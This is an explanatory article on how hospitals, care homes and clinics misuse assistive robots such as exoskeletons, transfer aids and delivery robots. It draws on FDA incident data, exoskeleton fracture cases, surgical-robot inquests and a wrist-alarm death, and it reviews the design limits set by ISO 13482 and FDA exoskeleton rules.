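# How institutions misuse assistive robots: untrained overseers, ignored alerts and use outside the design envelope

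## What assistive robots do and what the institution using them must provide

An assistive robot helps people with a disability, an illness or the effects of age, or helps staff care for them. Some lift people out of bed or support them as they walk. Others carry medicines, keep people company or watch for falls. A hospital, care home or home-care agency that buys or leases a robot and runs it under its own authority is the robot's deployer. The manufacturer is the company that designs the robot and puts it on the market. (The EU's AI Act also uses the term "deployer", but it calls the maker of an AI system its "provider".) The overseer is the person the deployer assigns to watch the robot, answer its alerts and stop it when necessary.

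A robot that works perfectly can still hurt someone if the institution using it puts an untrained person in charge, leaves alerts unanswered, or runs it somewhere the manufacturer never designed it to work. Figures on how often this happens are hard to find. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) found in *Robot Accident Investigation* that accident data are scarce for factory robots and even scarcer for robots that work among people. Much of the evidence on misuse therefore comes from related equipment, such as hoists, surgical robots and hospital alarms.

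### The main kinds of robot

Lifting and transfer aids move a person between bed, chair and toilet. The Hug, from the Japanese company FUJI, does this without a sling. *Investigating proficiency using a lift-type transfer support device for effective care* (2022) describes how it works. A caregiver slides two soft robotic arms under the person's armpits and presses a button. The arms rotate while the main shaft lowers, which moves the chest forward and lifts the buttocks, with the knees as the pivot. The shaft then rises and brings the person to standing. FUJI has registered the Hug with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and plans full American sales from fiscal 2026, according to *Research aimed at overseas expansion of the Hug transfer support robot* (2025), a project report from Japan's medical research agency, AMED. If a transfer goes wrong, the person can fall. The closest evidence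 on such falls is about ordinary hoists, for which FDA's *Patient Lifts* lists head injuries, fractures and deaths among the results.

A powered exoskeleton is a motorised frame that someone with weak or paralysed legs wears to walk. The ReWalk 7, which FDA (2025) cleared for sale in March of that year, has motors at the hips and knees, a tilt sensor that picks up the wearer's movements, and controls on the wrist and on a crutch. FDA's *Medical Devices; Physical Medicine Devices; Classification of the Powered Exoskeleton* (2015) lists the dangers of the whole class, starting with falls. It also lists pressure sores, changes in blood pressure, burns, electric shock, unexpected stops or movements of the device and, as a separate entry, "use error".

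Moxi, a wheeled delivery robot that can also handle objects, carries medicines and laboratory samples around more than 25 American hospitals. Its maker, Diligent Robotics (2026), began rolling out a second version in August 2026. A delivery robot can run into a patient, block a corridor or cause harm by bringing a medicine late. The company's chief executive describes hospital hallways as "full of fast-moving people, doors, and carts" and concedes that the first Moxi often had to move conservatively. She says in a press release that the new one moves more confidently with no loss of safety, but the release includes no collision figures.

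Medication dispensers hold a person's doses, release them at set hours and alert a carer when a dose stays in the tray. The Finnish company Evondos supplies one to home-care services in the Nordic countries. A fault can cause a missed dose, a double dose or the wrong tablets, and hours may pass before anyone notices.

Companion robots talk, sing, play games or simply respond to touch. Lovot, a knee-high Japanese robot on wheels, went into care centres in Singapore in early 2026 for a six-month study with about 70 older people, as The Straits Times' *Robots to mingle with seniors at care centres in Singapore* reported. A small robot that follows people around can trip them, but Winfield and colleagues worry as much about psychological harm to users who come to believe that the robot cares, rely on it too much or lose privacy to it. In a small example of the privacy risk from the Singapore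 report, an 80-year-old woman with dementia liked Lovot because she didn't have to worry about her words reaching other people, although the study collects data partly through cameras inside the robots.

Fall-detecting monitors may be sensors on a wall or a function inside a mobile robot. SafelyYou, an American company, sells care homes a camera system with software designed to detect falls. The dangerous fault in a monitor is failing to send an alert when someone is lying on the floor, because staff who have come to depend on it assume that nobody has fallen.

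Caregivers seem to want several of these machines. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) asked 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile about robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, monitor vital signs or assist with mobility. Respondents were mostly positive, especially about carrying and heavy physical work, but they doubted that the robots would be dependable and wanted people to oversee them. They were judging scenarios, so their answers show their attitudes, not how the robots behave on a ward.

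### What the manufacturer supplies and what the deployer supplies

The manufacturer sets and documents a robot's design envelope, which is the places, users, tasks and supervision for which it designed and tested the robot. The ReWalk 7 exoskeleton has an unusually clear one. People with a spinal injury between T7 and L5 (roughly, from the middle of the back to its base) may use it at home and in the community, provided that a "specially certified Companion" supervises. People with injuries at T4 to T6, which are higher and generally leave less control of the trunk, are cleared to use it only in rehabilitation institutions. The permitted terrain is level ground, mild slopes, stairs and curbs. The same exoskeleton on the same pavement can therefore be inside or outside its envelope, depending on who is wearing it and whether a certified companion is supervising.

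The FDA's 2015 order requires exoskeleton manufacturers to run clinical tests that take account of the level of supervision and the terrain, and to warn users against activities and environments that raise the risk. Manufacturers must also supply a training programme that teaches the clinician, the user and the companion to identify a safe environment. The institution must then check its own premises, because a manufacturer can teach people to recognise a safe floor but cannot inspect the floors in every building.

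That job falls to the deployer, which has to provide a suitable site, competent overseers and somebody to answer the alerts. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, gives care providers much the same advice about simpler equipment. HSE's *Moving and handling equipment* tells them to introduce equipment only after an assessment, and then to follow the care plan and the manufacturer's instructions. Separate HSE guidance for health and social care says that only people with adequate information, instruction and training should use work equipment. (How far the law turns such advice into liability is a separate matter.)

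Caregivers need practice with an assistive robot after their initial training. When researchers introduced the Hug to a Japanese care home, a trainer from the manufacturer spent one hour with the manager and several caregivers. Transfers took an average of 4.6 minutes in the second week and 3.0 minutes in the fifth. At a home with more than two years' practice, they took 1.5 minutes. The samples are tiny (seven timed transfers with two residents in that second week), and the study measured speed, which is a poor proxy for safety. Still, the caregivers clearly had a lot to learn after an hour's instruction. The researchers also noted that no defined standards exist for who should use the Hug or be lifted by it, so the home must also decide this.

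Accidents with patient hoists show what can happen when an institution doesn't meet its responsibilities. An NHS England alert first issued in October 2015 described a patient who fell from a sling while a member of staff worked the hoist alone (NHS England, 2019). The patient broke both ankles and later died. In the reports it reviewed, NHS England found staff who disregarded the required number of carers, slings of the wrong size, equipment that did not suit the person, and confusion over who was responsible for maintenance. Guidance on these problems already existed, but care providers had not reliably followed it.

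Staff shortages and leasing both make the deployer's share of the work harder. CBS News' *Bay Area adult day care center uses AI-powered robot to entertain clients* links the spread of assistive robots in American nursing homes and day centres to staff shortages, and a home with too few carers also has too few people to watch a robot. The Singapore operator says that its robots will not replace staff in supervision and that it plans no staff cuts, but other operators are not obliged to do the same. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that robot makers increasingly rent robot capacity to hospitals. NEURA Robotics leases a bed-moving robot for a fixed monthly fee, and Moxi's parent company expects $200,000 to $400,000 a year from each hospital. The maker may keep changing a leased robot. Diligent Robotics says that experience from its whole fleet feeds into regular software updates, so a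 nurse may be supervising a somewhat different robot a few months after training on it.

### Why a care home is harder than a factory

Factories dealt with much of this by putting robots behind barriers. An industrial robot typically works in a space laid out for it, and its operators take courses and follow strict safety protocols. Winfield and colleagues consider robots that work without a barrier, close to people and in messy, changing surroundings. Many of these people are old, ill or disabled, and have had about as much preparation as they would need to use a dishwasher. The paper concludes that accidents per robot will be more common than in industry. This was a forecast made without accident rates for care robots, but its premises describe an ordinary care home rather well.

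A knock that bruises a warehouse worker can break a frail 88-year-old's hip. A resident with dementia may walk towards a moving robot or fail to step out of its way. Staff also change, and an agency worker may arrive for a first shift in the building at eight in the evening, two hours after the only colleague who understands the robot has gone home. At night, fewer people are within earshot of an alert. Conditions in the building change too, as when somebody parks a wheelchair in the corridor, a bath overflows or a visitor brings a rug.

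Winfield and colleagues cite a Finnish analysis of 25 severe industrial accidents with robots and similar machines. Only about a fifth happened while the machine was running undisturbed, and many happened while somebody was dealing with a disturbance. A factory can try to keep disturbances rare, but a care home does not have that option.

### Three failures and the defences they defeat

An *untrained overseer* is a person in charge of the robot who has not learned its limits, what its alerts mean or how to stop it. An *ignored alert* is a signal from the robot that a person should look or act, which gets no useful response because nobody heard it, nobody believed it or somebody had muted it. *Use outside the design envelope* means using the robot in a place, on a person, for a task or under a level of supervision that the manufacturer did not design and test it for. The first and third definitions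 overlap when the manual requires a trained supervisor, because running the robot without one is then also use outside the design envelope, even in a suitable place.

Accident investigators often picture safety as a stack of slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a defence, such as an alarm, a backup system, an operator's training, a management decision or a regulation. Every defence has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. How well the stack protects people depends on whether the defences fail independently. In a hypothetical example, three defences each miss one dangerous event in ten. If they fail independently, one event in a thousand gets past all three. If a single cause makes all three fail on the same events, one in ten does.

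When a robot is used outside its design envelope, its own protections weaken because the manufacturer set its speed, braking and sensors for other conditions. Safety then depends more on its alerts, which help only if someone acts on them. If an alert is ignored, the overseer may still notice the danger and press stop, but only with enough training to recognise it. The overseer is often also the person who chose where to send the robot, so a lack of training can lead both to use outside the envelope and to a failure to stop the robot when it becomes dangerous.

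Winfield and colleagues describe a fictional case in which the alarm side of such a system fails. Rose, an elderly woman in a retirement complex, slips from a chair in her kitchen and lies on the floor. Her robot should detect the fall in one of several ways and call for help. She is too weak to call out to it from more than two metres away. Repeated wiping with disinfectant, which the complex required for infection control, has damaged its sensors. The sensors around the flat report through a wireless hub, but the robot keeps losing its connection to the hub. Rose has forgotten her alarm bracelet, which would not have helped because it depends on the same hub.

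The robot had detected the lost connection and asked aloud for help several times. The investigators in the story conclude that Rose probably did not understand the problem, and they recommend sending that alert to a maintenance engineer. An unanswered alert can therefore be the fault of whoever decided where to send it, rather than of the person who received it.

### An example: the robot on the ramp

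An invented case combines all three failures. A care home with 40 residents leases a mobile robot that carries items and reports falls. The manual restricts it to level, dry indoor floors and requires a trained person on duty whenever it is working. On earlier nights the robot gave traction warnings, which mean its wheels are losing grip, and somebody at the home muted them. Tonight an agency worker with no training on the robot is in charge. The worker sends it down a ramp, and it hits a resident.

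All of this is possible with current technology. A wheeled robot at a nursing home in Shenzhen already delivers items to set spots in residents' rooms, according to *How large is China's companion robot market?*, a report in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

The manufacturer's safeguards in the example were the limits in the manual and whatever braking and steering it had tested on level floors. Using the robot on a ramp exceeded those limits and went beyond the tested conditions. The traction warnings were another safeguard, but the home had switched them off before the shift began. The last safeguard was a worker who did not know that the manual ruled out ramps and may not have known how to stop the robot. The home had assigned that worker, so it contributed to every one of these failures, even though the worker alone chose the ramp.

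Correcting any one of the failures might have spared the resident, though this is more certain for some than for others. Keeping the robot on level floors would have prevented this collision. A trained worker would probably have known the rule about ramps. The effect of heeding the warnings is the hardest to judge, because worn tyres or a wet patch can also make wheels slip on a level floor, and a member of staff who investigated could have fixed the wheels without thinking about the ramp.

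## What incident records show about how institutions misuse them

The ramp example included every fact needed to trace the accident back to the care home. Records of real accidents are rarely that detailed. Often the only remaining record is a form with a few coded boxes and a short description, and the machine's manufacturer may have filled it in.

The FDA collects such forms in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers, distributors and "user facilities" such as hospitals must report to it, while individual clinicians and patients may do so voluntarily. According to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016), an analysis of the database, each entry gives the device, its maker, the dates, an event type, a free-text description and any comments from the manufacturer. The event type is "Malfunction", "Injury",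 "Death" or "Other". There is no event type for a hospital putting an untrained person in charge, so any evidence of that has to come from the free text.

To tell whether an incident record shows a failure by the institution, a reader needs to know who was operating the device, what training that person had, whether anyone had already reported a fault, whether the patient and the place matched the instructions, and who wrote the explanation. A rough test is whether the same machine, in the same condition, would probably have caused the harm at a careful institution too. If so, the cause was the device or bad luck.

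### Exoskeleton fractures: the frame, the fit or the patient

A case involving the Rex, a self-balancing exoskeleton from New Zealand, shows how hard that test can be to apply. A user with a spinal cord injury finished a supervised session and noticed swollen ankles and knees that evening. X-rays the next day showed matching fractures in both legs. *Risk management and regulations for lower limb medical exoskeletons* (He et al., 2017) retells the MAUDE report and lists three explanations from the manufacturer. One was the patient's osteoporosis. Another was that a spasm may have kicked the heel stops back and put the ankles and knees out of line with the frame. The third was that two ankle braces had restricted the patient's movement to below the range of motion specified for the device.

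The manufacturer's three explanations all point away from a mechanical defect, as one might expect, but they could still be right. If the braces caused the accident, whoever prepared the session took the patient outside the design envelope by adding them. The osteoporosis raises the question of whether anyone had checked the patient's bones. He and colleagues think the accident probably resulted from several mistakes: poor or missing training of the physiotherapists, unclear criteria for excluding patients, and no safeguard against joints working loose. The clinic was at least partly responsible for the training, while the manufacturer was responsible for the heel stops and probably for the unclear criteria.

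Device faults tend to look different from misuse. The same review found six MAUDE reports on another exoskeleton, the Ekso. All six concerned mechanical problems, such as a footplate coming off, and none led to an injury. *Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury* describes a trial in which two participants had three falls between them because of programming errors in the exoskeleton, and a third fell more than ten times because specialised crutches malfunctioned. Better-trained staff could not have corrected the programming, but the people running the trial had provided an overhead tether, which caught all three participants.

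As of May 2026, FDA's Total Product Life Cycle (TPLC) page for powered exoskeletons listed only 17 reports for 2021 to 2025, including six from 2024 and six from 2025. Between six and nine of the 17 involve a fracture; the exact number is uncertain because the page uses three overlapping fracture codes. Only two codes clearly concern how someone used the device, "use of incorrect control/treatment settings" and "improper or incorrect procedure or method", and each appears once. Seven reports carry a code meaning that nobody identified a device problem or a use problem, and four carry "insufficient information".

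Institutions may have misused exoskeletons more often than the one or two cases in five years that incident reports suggest. If a clinic never X-rayed a patient's feet and the patient then had a fracture, the report might well list no problem, because the device worked and the therapist used the controls correctly.

The published case reports are more informative, and they don't all point to the institution:

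- In a trial of American veterans, *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis*, two exoskeleton-related fractures occurred in the first year, during initial standing and stepping and without a fall. Radiology reports suggested that both people might already have had undiagnosed heel fractures. The researchers added X-rays of both feet to the screening and saw no more device-related fractures.
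- In *Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair users*, a participant broke both heel bones after two familiarisation sessions and one training session. An experienced physiotherapist had completed the screening and confirmed that the person could stand for at least 30 minutes, as the manufacturer recommended.
- Mahon, Nolan and colleagues (2024) report on a 54-year-old man with a complete spinal injury who broke both shinbones. Staff stopped his first session after about 15 minutes because his knees had swollen severely.
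- van Herpen, van Dijsseldonk and colleagues (2019) describe two more cases in *Description of two fractures during the use of a powered exoskeleton*. According to a later review, *Overground robotic training effects on walking and secondary health conditions*, they identified misalignment between the exoskeleton's joints and the user's as a main cause of leg fractures, especially in weakened bone.

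Misalignment can be the institution's fault, if a therapist picks the wrong frame size or fastens a strap badly, or the manufacturer's, if the straps let the leg shift even when fastened carefully. People with a spinal cord injury may feel no pain when the frame forces a joint the wrong way, so they may have no warning of an injury. He and colleagues found two fracture cases in which the injured person felt nothing and completed the session.

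Patient selection is just as hard to judge. Of 28 registered trials He and colleagues examined, 20 set criteria for bone health, but the criteria differed, and one required only "healthy bone density". *Overground robotic training effects on walking and secondary health conditions* concludes that researchers still can't define a bone-density threshold for excluding people. A clinic has plainly failed if it skips the manufacturer's screening, but if it screens a patient and still breaks their heel, it may have taken every precaution known at the time.

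Using an exoskeleton on patients outside the group approved by the regulator (off-label use) does not always cause serious harm. *Retrospective safety evaluation of the atalante exoskeleton in a clinical setting* (Previnaire, Baillet and colleagues, 2026) reviewed five years of off-label use at three French rehabilitation centres. The 33 patients had spinal injuries at T4 or higher. Over 546 sessions, one patient had a minor adverse event, with low blood pressure, fatigue and dizziness, and nobody broke a bone. The centres followed the manufacturer's list of contraindications, nurses checked patients' skin, and every patient had practised being upright beforehand.

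The manufacturer sponsored that study, and 33 patients are too few to settle much about fractures. Previnaire and colleagues quote an earlier estimate that 3.4% of people training with exoskeletons suffer one. If that were the true risk for these patients, a group of 33 would still have about a one in three chance of having no fractures (0.966³³ ≈ 0.32). The study does make it plausible that careful preparation can replace some of the protection an institution gives up when it uses a device with patients outside the approved group, but sending an untrained worker down a ramp with a robot involves no such preparation.

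### Gait robots: many small injuries

Stationary gait robots move a patient's legs through a walking pattern while a harness takes part of the body weight. They should be easier to use safely than an exoskeleton that walks across a room, because a therapist is present and there is no real chance of a fall. *Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events* (Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review of 50 studies with 985 participants, found more than 169 device-related events, affecting between 8% and 13% of participants. Most were minor, such as reddened skin, bruises, sore joints and discomfort from the harness.

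Cuffs and straps caused many of the skin injuries. Staff adjust them for each patient, so poor fitting probably caused some of these injuries, though the studies rarely give enough detail to tell. Every study in which patients had more than half their body weight supported reported some adverse event. This doesn't prove that the setting caused the harm, but it gives therapists a reason to watch it.

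The most serious injury was a broken shinbone. The patient had completed 18 half-hour sessions in a Lokomat, a treadmill robot with motorised leg braces, and complained of pain at the front of the knee at the start of the nineteenth. A scan afterwards found low bone density, but not low enough to have ruled out the training, so this accident, too, could have happened at an institution that followed the rules on patient selection.

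The review also shows that event counts depend heavily on who records them. Users of the LokoHelp robot had 259 reported events per 100 people, compared with three per 100 for the Gait Trainer GT, another robot. But one small LokoHelp study recorded 34 complaints from 16 people, most of them about the harness, and LokoHelp events had the lowest average severity of any robot in the comparison. A robot will look worse if researchers ask every patient about discomfort than if they record only obvious injuries.

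### Surgical robots: a large record, mostly about malfunctions

The data on surgical robots are much more extensive but now dated. Alemzadeh and colleagues found 10,624 MAUDE reports for 2000 to 2013, covering 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic procedures in the same period. A surgeon steers these machines throughout, so we can learn little from the accidents about how well people supervise a robot that moves by itself. They are more useful for studying how hospitals prepare staff for a machine that stops working.

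Alemzadeh and colleagues read the death and injury reports up to 2012 by hand. Of 86 deaths, the people reporting them attributed six to mistakes by the surgeon or staff and 43 to the inherent risks of surgery. The reports gave no usable cause for 27 of the deaths. Of 410 injuries, 254 involved a device malfunction, 29 involved a mistake by the surgeon or staff, and 17 came from positioning the patient badly.

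The share of harm attributed to hospitals changes a lot depending on who classifies the incidents, so they may be responsible for more than the tenth or so that this figure suggests. In an earlier study of 50 gynaecological injuries and deaths from the same database, which Alemzadeh and colleagues summarise, operator error accounted for 21% and technical failure for 14%.

Listing only one cause for each accident also hides what the institution contributed. In a heart or chest operation that Alemzadeh and colleagues examined closely, an electronic component failed and the robot displayed an unrecoverable error. The surgeon decided to move the camera by hand instead of switching to a non-robotic procedure. The operation ran very long, the carbon dioxide holding the patient's body cavity open escaped, and the patient was injured. The researchers also identified inadequate training and troubleshooting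 procedures for such errors. A tally that allowed one cause per accident would probably list a malfunction and omit the training problem. Across the reports they reviewed in depth, the researchers found staff with too little experience of emergencies, staff who had not learned particular features of the system, and inadequate equipment checks before procedures.

Later counts are narrower. In *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found 521 reports on robot-assisted hip replacement for 2017 to 2021. Hardware failure during the operation made up 56% of the events. In *Robotic stapler use*, Giffen, Ezzone and Ekwenna (2021) counted 31 complications since 2014 serious enough to need at least drug treatment. A July 2026 review, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, still calls the older study the most comprehensive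 source.

### The Freeman Hospital inquest

We learn more from inquests than from database entries because a coroner hears witnesses and can ask what the institution did before the accident. Stephen Pettitt, 69, died in March 2015, days after a robot-assisted operation to repair a heart valve at the Freeman Hospital in Newcastle. According to BBC News' *Newcastle robot surgery inquest*, he was the first patient in the UK to have the treatment.

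The inquest heard that the lead surgeon had received no one-to-one training on the robot and had been "running before he could walk". *Robotic surgery and the coroner*, by the law firm Penningtons, recounts that he had practised on the equipment without supervision or guidance and had watched other surgeons perform only four such operations. Eastern Eye's *Heart surgeon turned down training on pioneering robot he used in operation* reports that he had turned down a chance to train.

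If the surgeon did refuse training, that counts against him, but the hospital was still responsible for deciding whether he was ready to operate. The coroner, Karen Dilks, found an "absence of any benchmark" for training in new procedures, so the hospital had no agreed standard for turning him down.

Supervision during the operation was also weak. Two proctors (experts who advise a team that is new to a procedure) left partway through, and Eastern Eye reported that they told nobody they were going. Pettitt might not have been saved even if they had stayed. The inquest heard that they were not registered with Britain's General Medical Council and could not have intervened, so the hospital could rely on them only for advice.

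The coroner attributed Pettitt's death to complications of the operation and, in part, to the use of robotic assistance. In the BBC's account, she criticised the training arrangements but did not name them as the medical cause. The inquest heard that Pettitt would more likely than not have survived conventional surgery, which carried a 1% to 2% risk of death. The hospital trust's medical director apologised for failing to provide the standard of care patients could reasonably expect, and the trust ended its robotic heart programme.

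### A broken wrist alarm

Anoush Summers was 77, frail and prone to falls. She lived alone in London, and carers visited her twice a day. Somebody reported on 6 January 2024 that her wrist alarm was broken. She fell at home some time after 4.45 pm on 11 January, and a carer found her at nine the next morning, still wearing the alarm. She died of hypothermia two days later. The assistant coroner concluded that the lack of a working alarm had probably contributed to her death (Buckett, 2024).

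A wrist alarm does the same job as the call function of a fall-detecting monitor, though it is not a robot, and this case closely resembles the fictional one about Rose. Five days passed between the report and the fall, so at two visits a day, carers had around ten opportunities to chase a replacement. Buckett found that none of them had made sure anyone replaced the alarm or told the local authority. The last carer to see Summers before the fall did not know the alarm was broken because she had not read the care notes, and nobody had clearly told carers how much of the notes they should read. None of the carers had received training or guidance on testing wrist alarms.

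Responsibility for the alarm was split. The local authority had engaged one company to supply and repair alarms, while another company provided carers. Buckett could identify no clear system between the care company and the authority for reporting faults. A care home that leases a robot from one company and hires night staff through another could easily have the same gap.

Someone reported that the alarm had stopped working, and no one answered the report. The alarm raised no alert that anyone could have ignored. Its silence no longer meant anything, but a person who hadn't heard about the fault could reasonably have taken it as a sign that nothing was wrong.

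### The cases by type of failure

The table classifies these cases and the hoist death from the NHS England alert described earlier. The classifications are judgements based on what each record supports, and several could change if more facts emerged.

| Failure | Case | Evidence against the institution | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained overseer | Robotic heart surgery at the Freeman Hospital (BBC News) | No benchmark for training; no one-to-one training for the lead surgeon | The surgeon reportedly declined training |
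| Untrained overseer | Long operation after a robot error (Alemzadeh and colleagues) | Inadequate training and troubleshooting procedures | A component failed first |
| Unanswered alert | No case here involves this failure alone | | |
| Unsuitable place or person | Two fractures in the veterans' exoskeleton trial | No foot X-rays during screening in the first year | The need for them became clear only afterwards |
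| Several together | Fractures in both legs with the Rex (He and colleagues) | Probably poor training; possibly unsuitable braces and fragile bones | Unclear exclusion criteria and loose joints were partly the maker's problem |
| Several together | Death of Anoush Summers (Buckett) | Unanswered fault report; carers untrained in testing alarms; unclear duties | Three organisations shared the work |
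| Several together | Fatal fall from a hoist sling (NHS England) | One person working the hoist alone | The alert gives few details of the individual case |
| No deployer failure shown | Two broken heels in the wheelchair users' study | None: staff completed the screening and the maker's standing test | The cause remains uncertain |

No entry involves a robot used in an unsuitable building, although that seems the most likely failure for a wheeled robot. Most of these cases come from exoskeleton trials and operating theatres, where someone has already checked the floors. MAUDE also covers only medical devices, so if a companion or delivery robot sold as ordinary equipment knocked a resident over, the accident might never be recorded there.

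### Why nobody can calculate a rate

These records cannot be used to calculate how often deployers fail, because they lack both a count of failures and a count of the hours, sessions or patients in which a failure could have happened.

FDA's exoskeleton page does not show how many exoskeletons are in use or for how long, so the rise from one report in 2023 to six in 2024 could mean that more people were using them, that clinics had become careless, or that clinics were reporting more conscientiously. The manufacturer of surgical robots does publish the number of procedures, but malfunctions still appear to be underreported. Alemzadeh and colleagues calculated 0.46 reported malfunctions per 100 procedures, while hospitals that published their own figures averaged about three per 100. If those hospitals were typical, MAUDE was missing roughly five malfunctions in six.

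Reporting habits also change. Reports of broken surgical instruments jumped after mid-2012, though the instruments may have been breaking at the same rate all along. Alemzadeh and colleagues suggest the increase could reflect a change in the manufacturer's reporting practice, along with public concern about robotic surgery in early 2013.

Failures by the institution are even harder to count. Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the surgical-robot reports, and the rest were voluntary. Many of the manufacturers' reports presumably began with a call from a hospital, but a company learns only what the hospital tells it, and a hospital has little reason to disclose that the operator was untrained. Alemzadeh and colleagues note that events caused by human error are less likely to reach the database.

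Incident records are also biased in the other direction, because a manufacturer that writes "user error" moves the blame away from its own product. Even when the label is accurate, it may cover only the mistake of the person nearest the machine and leave out what led to it. A physiotherapist who fastens an ankle strap badly has made an error, but the report may not record whether the clinic had ever shown that physiotherapist how to do it. Finding out takes an accident investigation, which a database form cannot replace. Because some failures are missing from the record and others are wrongly blamed on users, there is no obvious way to correct the total.

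Europe offers no easy alternative. Bessler and colleagues noted in 2020 that it had no equivalent of MAUDE in operation.

Clinical trials have a known number of participants, but many report little about harm. Only 36 of the 87 studies in *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments* gave any information on adverse effects. Trials also grade injuries differently, and some don't class a fracture as serious, according to *Multicentric investigation on the safety, feasibility and usability*, a study of the ABLE exoskeleton. *Clinical Application of Wearable Devices in Stroke Rehabilitation* found that most of the 38 studies it covered reported no serious device-related harm, but that the methods of looking for it varied considerably.

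A small trial with no accidents is weak evidence of safety. Haba, Miyashita and colleagues (2026) placed the companion robot Lovot in two Japanese care facilities for two fortnights per unit. *Nonverbal AI-Based Communication Robot for Staff in Disaster-Affected Care Facilities* analyses the responses of 49 staff. The researchers received no reports of robot-related adverse events, but even if a harm affected one person in 50, a group of that size would have no cases more than a third of the time. Most of the participants were also working-age staff, who can step over a small robot much more easily than a resident with a walking frame can.

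A larger trial would reduce that uncertainty but add little evidence about deployers. Researchers usually choose suitable patients and put trained professionals beside them, and some also use an overhead tether. He and colleagues warn that the low number of falls and fractures in such studies may therefore underestimate the risk in the community. These trials are even less useful for finding deployer failures, because they exclude untrained overseers and unsuitable patients from the start.

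*Randomized, crossover clinical trial on the safety, feasibility, and usability*, a 2025 trial of the ABLE exoskeleton, recorded 17 adverse events in 100 sessions with the exoskeleton and 31 in 100 sessions with conventional leg braces. Counting the sessions as well as the events makes it possible to calculate a rate. A care home could do the same for its own robots, but it would have to log every session, including the uneventful ones, along with who was in charge and what training that person had.

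## Checking that the place, the person and the task match the robot's design

The home can use a log of every session to tell which ones went outside the design envelope only if it knows what the manufacturer designed the robot to do. The limits may be in the manual, a regulator's clearance documents or a label on the machine, but the manufacturer usually keeps the reasons for them in its own files.

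### How a manufacturer sets the limits

The usual method comes from ISO 12100, the international standard for assessing and reducing the risks of machinery. The designer first records who will use the machine and with what training, where it will work, how much room it needs and how long its parts will last. These limits have to allow for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which has its own legal meaning. The designer then looks for hazards within the limits and estimates each risk from how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. Likelihood depends on how often people come near the hazard, how often something goes wrong, and whether a person could get out of the way in time. People in a dementia unit are much less likely to get out of the way than people in a warehouse.

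If a risk is too high, the designer first tries to remove the hazard, for example by making the robot lighter or slower. If that isn't possible, the designer adds a safeguard, such as a bumper that cuts power to the wheels on contact. Warnings and instructions come last because they work only if somebody reads and follows them.

A robot could be kept off ramps by wheels too small to mount one, a tilt sensor that stops it at the top, or a sentence in the manual forbidding it. In the earlier ramp example, the manufacturer relied on the manual, so the protection depended entirely on the home's staff. For each limit in a manual, a deployer can check whether the robot enforces it, because the home has to enforce any limit the robot doesn't.

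The manufacturer's tests affect how seriously to take each limit. "Level, dry floors only" may mean that the robot tipped over on a slope, or that the company ran every test on a level floor and doesn't know what happens on a slope. The wording is the same either way, so the deployer has to ask the manufacturer which is true.

### ISO 13482 and its gaps

ISO 13482 applies this method to robots that work outside factories and close to people. The first edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and robots that carry people. Britain's standards body, BSI, tells manufacturers to assess each model separately for hazards such as battery charging, falling over, and exposure to water, dust or extreme temperatures. The standard excludes medical devices, so it can apply to a delivery robot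 in a corridor but not to a medical exoskeleton such as the ReWalk.

In June 2026 ISO's catalogue still listed the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 as current, marked for revision, and its replacement as a final draft awaiting approval. The testing company Intertek already offers a webinar on an "EN ISO 13482:2026" in its *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, so the new edition may be out by now or about to appear. This changes little at first for most deployers, because the consultation draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), does not apply to robots made before its publication, and a home leasing a robot this autumn will probably get one designed under the old edition.

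*On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* criticises the old edition for having no requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders, and for treating public places as if they had the same hazards as houses and offices. The paper points to crowds, social rules about how closely to pass someone, and people who misbehave around robots. The criticism also applies fairly well to care homes, though they aren't public spaces. The corridor outside the dining room is crowded at noon, and a resident with dementia may grab a robot without meaning any harm. Most of the people near a delivery robot are not its users, and probably nobody asked them whether they wanted it there.

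The standard is also weak on collisions. The 2014 edition states that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits existed when ISO published it. The 2024 draft refers designers to a separate standard on how fast parts of the human body approach a machine, but a footnote tells them to consider whether such figures suit the robot's users, "especially for elderly people and children". A robot can therefore meet the standard in full without its maker knowing how hard an impact a frail person's hip can withstand.

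The draft drops the clauses on robots that carry people, covers wearable robots in much more detail and adds requirements for robots that use lifts. It also has clauses on sensing the floor surface and on limiting where a robot may operate, and an annex on evaluating braking distance. These changes should help, but the draft assigns its safety requirements to the manufacturer and the supplier, and none to the care home that chooses which corridors the robot uses. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reported on 30 September that a new American standard covers the user's responsibilities in the daily operation of industrial mobile robots. That is closer to what a deployer needs, and a hospital could borrow from it, although the standard was written for manufacturing.

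Research may not fill the gap quickly. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, fewer concerned standards, and key standards were adapting more slowly than the technology. Humanoids are now a small part of the assistive market, but the same committees write the rules for wheeled robots.

### Exoskeletons: injury, place and supervisor together

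The American rules for powered exoskeletons go further than ISO 13482, because they make evidence about supervision and surroundings a condition of sale. The full rule appears in *Atalante X* (2023), an FDA clearance file republished by the software company Innolitics. The rule also requires simulated use under worst-case conditions after durability testing, and checks on whether liquid and dust can get in. The labelling must describe the conditions of the clinical tests, so that a clinic can compare them with its own floors and staffing.

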